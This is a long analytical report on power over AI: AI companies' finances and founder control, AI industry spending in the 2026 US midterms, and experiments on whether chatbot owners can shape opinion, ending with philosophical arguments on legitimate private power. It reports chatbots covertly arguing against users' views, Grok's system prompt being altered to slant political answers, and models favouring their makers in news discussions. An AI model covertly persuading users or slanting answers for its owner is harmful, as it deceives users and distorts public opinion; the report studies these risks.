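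SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and almost as much in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's financial position is less clear. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) emphasise its losses and its $417 billion of future leases in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz replies that a reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, and that the business itself took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

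Anthropic's spending commitments are the larger danger. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. The company must keep growing or raising money, and a fall in investors' confidence could ruin it. Its suppliers also have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing, though Zinner adds that this does not show that any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

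Anthropic raised about $117 billion in outside capital, yet its founders' voting power increased. The public bought shares that the founders can always outvote, and the suppliers bought shares with no general vote. Investors can refuse such terms, but so far they have been eager to buy.

Ordinary savers own part of these companies through pension and index funds. Ontario's teachers' pension plan, for instance, invested in Anthropic in 2025. This spreads the profits a little, though hardly at all to poorer households, and it spreads control even less. At Nvidia the funds' votes count, but professional managers usually cast them on savers' behalf. At Meta and SpaceX, the world's pension funds would be outvoted even if they all voted together.

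### Measuring power over AI

Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of a market and adding the results. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three companies scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score is the same whether each company belongs to a million savers or to one founder, so it doesn't measure who controls them. Stanford's AI Index has a tool that scores countries on things like research and infrastructure, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose, but neither ranks the people who control the companies.

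Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a measure for this purpose in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Their index would cover the bases, means, scope and degree of power. Suppose a company threatens to cut off a hospital's AI system unless the hospital accepts a higher price. The base is control of the system, the means is the threat, the scope is what the hospital pays, and the degree is how likely the hospital is to give in.

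The index is still only a framework, and Kim and colleagues have taken the first of the ten steps that an international handbook recommends for building one. They suggest that panels of researchers, officials, companies and campaigners choose the indicators over several rounds of questions. They also warn against treating money as power, and the company records support that warning. Huang is about six times as rich as any of Anthropic's founders, but Nvidia's other shareholders could vote him out.

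Combining everything into one score would also be difficult, because somebody would have to decide how to weigh data centres against a seat beside a president. A more serious weakness is that Kim and colleagues limit the index to power that people actually exercise, so Musk's right to block his own removal would not count until somebody tried to remove him.

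## Election records: AI money in the 2026 US midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which the AI industry spent heavily. Its super PACs put $79 million into races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). One camp wanted Congress to override the AI laws that states had begun to pass, and the other wanted stronger safeguards. The results give some idea of whether AI fortunes can buy policy, although winning a seat doesn't guarantee a change in the law.

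### Two camps

Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but some nonprofits, known in US tax law as 501(c)(4) organisations, can keep theirs secret. Critics call them "dark money" groups. Elections cannot be their main activity, which usually means they must spend less than half of their money on elections. If one gives to a super PAC, the public learns only the nonprofit's name.

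Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists donations of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. These three households supplied more than nine tenths of the $80.8 million that the committees reported raising. The network has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for candidates who support data centres. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on policy without disclosing its donors.

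Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. It also has an arm for each party and a nonprofit. The nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its best-known backer is Anthropic. In 2025, as President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it, so both camps have been accused of self-interest.

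Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that the group may not use either donation to influence any candidate's election. Many news reports, including Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), had described the first gift as money to back candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. By then, the belief that the money could back candidates had probably helped Public First by making the group look like a match for Leading the Future.

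The restriction also limits election spending less than it appears to. If a nonprofit has to keep its election spending below half of its total, spending $40 million on public education lets it spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Public education can also be hard to distinguish from election work. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him, which may not count as election work. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

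Meta has its own committees. *The Nation* (2026) lists four, including Forge the Future Project and American Technology Excellence Project. The *New York Times* reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politicians. Counts of spending on congressional races exclude this money.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals vary because some measure what donors gave and others measure what super PACs spent on particular candidates. The largest total, in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), includes gifts to nonprofits. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports Leading the Future's own figure, which also covers its affiliates.

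| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs for or against candidates for Congress, to 3 November | White |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks on primaries | Sledge |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future's spending in 50 races | Citation Needed |
| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said by April that they had raised | Axios |
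| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It reported raising $80.8 million, about $23 million of which it neither kept nor spent on candidates for Congress. Some of that $23 million presumably paid for staff, research and gifts to other groups.

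By White's count, $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. About half of that $50.2 million went to a single contest between Democrats, so the difference doesn't mean that the industry prefers Democrats.

### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Stan puts the pro-safety spending at about $15 million, apparently because that figure covers only Public First. Sledge puts the combined spending of Leading the Future and Public First at $21.3 million,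 which would make Public First's share closer to $13 million.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, though Lasher had been the favourite anyway. It gained little else, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised after winning to pursue the same regulation as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who found it telling that Leading the Future didn't celebrate.

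Lasher, who won in Manhattan, also had a rich supporter. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support him. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, this makes $18 million that helped Lasher, almost as much as the $19 million that helped Bores, who had the most AI money behind him. The result therefore does not show that a candidate can do without rich supporters.

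### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

After New York, the AI networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs.

In one large exception, two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, by Stan's count. An earlier count by White was nearly $4.1 million, and a later one by Citation Needed was $5.2 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

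Andrews's attack may have worked in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans supported by either AI camp in the closest races lost. Public First spent $600,000 against the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat, and $960,000 helping the Alabama Republican Rhett Marques win a primary before he lost in November (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI camp paid for the advertisements.

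### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), White separated the races by how close they were expected to be:

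| Fairshake's races | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still claimed an 80 percent win rate. A win rate also counts every race equally, regardless of spending. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, or less than $4 million in total. They spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and he won. In a win rate, success in all 26 seats would outweigh the Ohio loss 26 to 1. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing causes.

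The same caution applies to figures that make the industries look weak. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the $74.7 million went to Ohio, and no AI super PAC made a bet that large.

It can still make sense to give money to a candidate who is certain to win, because the winner will sit in Congress and may remember who helped. AI companies and executives also gave directly to campaigns. Citation Needed's *Elections* records $108,887 in these donations to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both had safe seats, so the donors were evidently not trying to affect who won.

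### What voters said about AI

Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and all but one went against the data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns approved outright bans, and four more banned data centres that use over 25 megawatts.

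These were mostly local questions, and they probably arose where opposition was already strong, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. A company blocked in one county can also build in the next. But polls also found majorities opposed to new data centres and concerned about AI. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found 70 percent of Americans opposed to AI data centres in their area, and in an NBC News poll cited by Rogelberg, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Another poll, quoted in Anthropic's February announcement, found that 69 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

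People also dislike the kind of spending both camps did. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 80 percent of American adults said large campaign donors had too much influence over Congress, and 72 percent wanted limits on political spending.

A widely held opinion can still decide few votes. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen faster than any other. Politicians can usually disappoint voters on their 29th priority with little electoral risk. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win on issues that voters pay little attention to, and to lose its advantage when they start to care. Voters now pay attention to data centres, because they can see them and blame them for their electricity bills, but they still pay little attention to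 rules about testing AI models.

Fortune (2026) reported that the super PACs' advertisements in the March Illinois primaries only occasionally referred to AI or crypto, and instead promised to fight the Trump administration. Voters could therefore see the advertisements many times without learning what the sponsors wanted from Congress.

### Influence that election results don't show

In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had already told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter a distraction (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Altman was mostly right if the aim was to choose members of Congress,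 but the money may have had other effects.

One is deterrence. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Suppose a representative in a close seat expects that sponsoring an AI bill would attract $5 million in attack ads and cut the chance of re-election from 60 to 55 percent. The representative might well drop the bill without the super PAC spending anything.

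Some legislators were not deterred. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to abandon a bill on AI transparency. He attacked AI money in his campaign for the state Senate and won. Lasher saw $8 million go towards defeating Bores and still promised to regulate AI. But these examples are weak evidence of how common defiance is, because politicians who quietly drop a bill don't make the news. A better test would compare how often legislators in close and safe seats sponsored AI bills before and after Leading the Future appeared.

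The crypto industry's experience is the best reason to take deterrence seriously. The industry spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for digital coins tied to the dollar and was one of the industry's main goals. Many Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may have influenced some of them, though the Trump administration also wanted the law. Brown's victory in 2026 may make Fairshake less frightening, but it came more than a year after the law passed.

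Lobbying costs more than the elections did. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is about 1.6 times what AI super PACs spent on candidates over the whole election cycle. No comparable total exists yet for 2026, but the partial figures are high:

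- From January to March, 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for just six companies, more than one for every two members of Congress.
- From April to June, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, which were records for both (Quartz (2026)).
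- From July to September, Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

These company figures cover all the subjects a company lobbied on, so they should not be added to the 2025 total. They also don't show whether the lobbying worked. The sums at stake help explain the spending. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the projected cost at close to $3.3 billion. That is about 40 times the AI super PACs' total spending. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, has called for an end to the exemption, but the Texas legislature would have to agree.

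The AI industry could also spend far more than it did. Its $79 million is less than one ten-thousandth of Elon Musk's fortune. More money does not guarantee a better result, as Ohio showed, but a failure at this level of spending does not show what would happen if the industry spent a hundred times as much.

### The attempt to override state laws

Congress did not give the industry the national rules it wanted, which is the most direct test of the industry's influence. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Several states passed new transparency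 laws in 2026. When the midterms ended, Leading the Future was still asking for a national law that would override state laws.

This is a defeat for some very rich people, though it happened partly because they needed Congress to act. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so stopping a law is much easier than passing one. Congress has not passed binding safety rules for advanced AI either, which suits companies that want light regulation.

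The industry had more success with the details of the RAISE Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. In December, six months before Manhattan voted on Alex Bores, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Nobody can say how much of that reduction was due to lobbying.

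## Experiments: whether owners of AI systems can shape opinion

A super PAC has to buy voters' attention, but a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day already has it and can change the answers by editing a few lines of instructions. The Associated Press was in a similar position in 1876, but its rivals could read its reports and attack them. That is harder with a chatbot, because its answers are private and differ from one user to the next.

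The political influence an owner gains from an AI system depends on how well the system persuades people when they listen to it and how often they listen.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

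| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare. After the AI beat them, they received coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place. They then improved slightly, but this could be due to chance.

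The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more and faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Opinions moved further in conversations with more factual claims. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

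In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

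Opinions of candidates seem harder to change than opinions of policies. PsyPost describes a study in which a six-minute chat shifted support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100, which is still a lot for a campaign. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested 19,145 people and found that chatbots persuade better than standard campaign advertisements.

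### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the chatbot has to wait for an opening. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then divided the voters at random into three groups for eight weeks:

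- One group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- One group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- One group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against the user's view.

The hidden argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an uncertainty range from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller set of questions with a five-point scale, the hidden argument produced a shift of 0.05 and the open conversation a shift of 0.49. The researchers measured the effect of the hidden argument at the end of the eight weeks and that of the open conversation straight after it, so neither figure shows how long the change lasted.

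The two studies found similar effects from open persuasion, although they measured them differently. The 21-point figure is based on the number of people who moved into the "support" column, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement along a scale. A shift of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 12 percent of the scale's length, almost the same as the AI's 13 points out of 100 in the British experiment with debaters.

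Hidden persuasion was about ten times weaker than open persuasion, partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the hidden-argument group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. But adjusting for this only raises the effect from 0.05 to about 0.09, so rarity explains a factor of roughly two. The other factor of five presumably comes from a weaker message. The hidden argument had a median of 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words for the open argument.

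An owner would persuade users more effectively by having the chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but the influence would be easier to spot. Even with this restrained version, users were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Slant in a task the user has already chosen

Hidden influence works better when the user has already brought up the subject. In an earlier part of the same study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised it made people view social media more favourably, and about three fifths of the effect remained three weeks later.

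Writing assistants can also shift their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their posts and their later survey answers moved towards that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two larger experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on subjects such as the death penalty and felons' voting rights. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, opinions moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who rejected the suggested text. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it did little to reduce the effect.

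An effect of half a point is about as large as that of the *open* conversation in the basic-income experiment. So a company can hide its influence and still have a large effect, at least briefly, if people are already thinking about the issue. However, the researchers had set the topic, and few people write about the death penalty in an ordinary week.

A slanted chatbot can also change people's decisions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans divided a public budget after talking to a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to a biased chatbot moved their budgets towards its side more than those who talked to the neutral one, even when this went against their own politics. Only 54 percent of the people with a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased.

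Making people doubt a view may be easier than making them hold it more firmly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* compared persuasive conversations with non-political ones and found that AI could reduce people's confidence in their opinions for up to 21 days but could not increase it. That would help an owner trying to stop a new law more than one trying to pass it.

### X's feed

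A social media feed can show people political content even if they never bring up politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. They randomly assigned people to either the feed that X's algorithm selects or a chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

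Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinion to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise Republican issues such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties did not change. Relative to how much opinions vary between people, the overall shift was more than three times the shift produced by the stealth chatbot.

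Switching the algorithm *off* had no detectable effect on political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who had used the algorithm had already followed the conservative activists it showed them, and went on seeing their posts. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who don't. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a later owner or a regulator could not undo the feed's influence just by turning the algorithm off. Their explanation would also account for why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

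The experiment doesn't show that Musk caused the slant, and an owner can have this kind of influence without trying to. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, and the experiment's fieldwork took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on X. Its behaviour changed conspicuously three times in 2025 because of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot.

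| Month | What happened | What xAI confirmed | What it denied or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee made the change without approval, and the company reversed it | It denied that Musk was involved |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Somebody got round the review process and changed the prompt | It did not say what happened to the staff involved |
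| July | The prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok praised Hitler | It apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction | How far Musk directed the changes |

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the February explanation came from xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told a user in May that its creators had instructed it to discuss white genocide, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence. People suspected Musk because he had made similar claims about South Africa, but that isn't proof either.

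The evidence that Musk was personally involved is strongest for the summer. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). He presumably had the answer changed, though his promise doesn't show what he told his engineers.

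The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok using the prompts from different dates. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a business version that ran without these prompts was much more neutral. So a few sentences of instructions were enough to slant the chatbot's answers, but not to control them precisely.

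Users spotted these changes quickly because they were crude. Nobody can count the changes users missed, and nobody measured whether any of the changes altered what people believed.

Finding subtler slants requires statistics. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. Responses from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI models were more favorable to the models' makers than to the other companies, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba models showed no clear sign of this. In one example, DeepSeek's model wrote that an accusation against DeepSeek was not a valid reason to regulate it more. The study can't show whether any company intended this favoritism. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise could not determine why Grok's answers on abortion differed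 between a version tested in February 2026 and one tested in July, and outsiders can no longer query the older version.

### Rivals, and users who can leave

People can switch to another chatbot, and they tend to choose one that agrees with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could pick a chatbot for checking facts, and 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. So an openly partisan owner would mostly reach people who already shared their politics.

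A partisan reputation also makes a chatbot less convincing. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested 2,144 Americans and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured the other party. Some of them also saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

Rival companies' influence on opinion may cancel out. When researchers insisted that AI models name one candidate in almost 500 midterm races, Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 97 percent (IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026)). The researchers used an interface meant for software developers, and the ordinary apps refused to choose. As with the railways, rivalry would be less of a check where all the companies wanted the same thing.

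The experiments probably overstate how much owners can shape opinion in some ways and understate it in others. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, and its users might have trusted it for years rather than four weeks.

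Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive as the studies suggest, there should be signs of it in real politics by now, and there aren't. This is a good argument against enormous effects but a much weaker one against small effects, because an ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about three points and could easily miss a one-point shift.

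### One point in a close election

Suppose a million people vote in a state election with two candidates. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Assume the same is true of voters and that half of these users, or 250,000 people, rely on one company's chatbot. If hidden persuasion raises the favoured candidate's support among them by 1 percentage point, 2,500 people switch sides. The margin changes by 5,000 votes, or 0.5 percentage points.

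The result depends heavily on whom the chatbot reaches. Only 8 percent of Americans use chatbots for election information, according to Pew figures reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). If half of them use this company's chatbot, it reaches 4 percent of voters.

| Who is persuaded, and how | Share of voters | Shift among them | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
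| All the company's users, covertly | 25% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Users who ask about the election, covertly | 4% | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| Users who ask about the election, openly | 4% | 21 points | 1.7 points |

The last row is far too high for most elections, because it assumes that voters' views of a well-known candidate are as easy to change as their views on basic income. The first row is probably too high as well. The chatbot in the experiment always argued against the user's view, but if an owner backed one candidate, about half the users would already agree. That alone could halve the effect. The 1-point estimate is also so uncertain that the true change in the first row could be anywhere from zero to nearly 2 points.

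A half-point change in the margin would have reversed the 2020 presidential results in Georgia and Arizona, but Joe Biden would still have won the presidency. It would also have reversed the 2000 result in Florida, where 537 votes decided who became president. Elections that close are rare and hard to predict, so a donor has to guess where to spend. A chatbot's owner could give it the same instruction for every race at almost no extra cost.

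## Philosophical argument: when private power over others is legitimate

In the United States, a chatbot's owner who told it to favour one candidate would probably break no law, but that doesn't settle whether the owner has any right to that power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) describes the basic problem of legitimacy as explaining why some people may hold power over others in a society of free and equal people. Philosophers have mostly asked this about governments, but it applies to companies too.

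Suppose Ruth founded an AI company in a democracy and still owns it. Nobody had to buy from her, and she has never broken a law. Her company's taxes supply half of the government's revenue, and ministers, schools and most voters ask its systems for advice. So far she has neither changed that advice nor moved the company abroad, but she could lawfully do either tomorrow.

### Whether she earned it

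The simplest defence of Ruth is that she came by her money fairly. Robert Nozick developed this defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people have a right to whatever they fairly acquire that nobody owned, and to whatever others freely give or sell them. His entitlement theory calls for correcting past theft, but not inequality by itself.

Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks is fair. A million fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. If the fans had a right to their quarters, Nozick asks, how could it be unfair for Chamberlain to have them now? To preserve the original distribution, the government would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they liked, or keep taking it from those they paid. Ruth's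 fortune could have grown in the same way. If 40 million customers each pay her company $20 a month, it takes in $9.6 billion a year.

Nozick would object to Ruth's taxes rather than her fortune, since he compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. He also argued that rich people would have less influence to buy if the state did little more than prevent force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts, because it would have few favours to sell.

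The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the fans are thinking about basketball when they pay and may not have considered how much power Chamberlain could gain over them, and that people who never bought a ticket haven't agreed to anything. Likewise, a customer who pays Ruth for help with bookkeeping doesn't agree to her having power over the national budget. Nozick could answer that outsiders have no complaint as long as a sale leaves their property alone, but this assumes that property rights are the only claims people have against each other, which his critics deny.

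Even Nozick put a limit on ownership. He thought nobody may take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, because everyone else would be worse off than if it had stayed unowned. But he thought a researcher who invents a medicine may refuse to sell it, because the sick are no worse off than if it had never been invented. He would presumably compare Ruth to the researcher, though that comparison becomes weaker if her company causes other ways of earning a living or getting advice to disappear.

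### Keeping money out of politics

Michael Walzer accepts that some people will be much richer than others, but he wants to limit what money can buy. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that different goods should be distributed for different reasons. Medical care should go to the sick and public office to people citizens choose, while yachts can go to anyone who pays. On this view, buying votes, court verdicts or exemption from military service is unjust even with honestly earned money.

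Walzer discusses George Pullman, who owned the town where many of his company's workers lived, including the houses, shops and church, and ran it without an elected government. The workers went on strike in 1894, and the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town in 1898. Walzer argues that nobody should own a town, since its residents are citizens and should govern themselves, and then asks why a large factory should be different. If Ruth's position let her decide public policy, Walzer would object to her power for the same reason.

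It is less clear that Ruth has *bought* anything she shouldn't have. Ministers pay her for advice, and the government depends on her because she pays what she owes. Walzer also relies on a society's shared understanding of what each good is for, but people can disagree about this, as Americans do about whether campaign spending is free speech or a purchase of power. And if everybody in a country believed that the rich should rule, Walzer would have trouble explaining why they shouldn't.

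John Rawls's theory doesn't depend on local beliefs in this way. He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor in it. He thinks they would first secure equal basic liberties, then allow economic inequality only where it made the poorest as well off as possible. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1982) distinguishes a liberty from its worth. Rich and poor people may have the same right to travel, but the rich can make more use of it. Rawls generally accepts such differences if the poorest would have even less under a more equal system.

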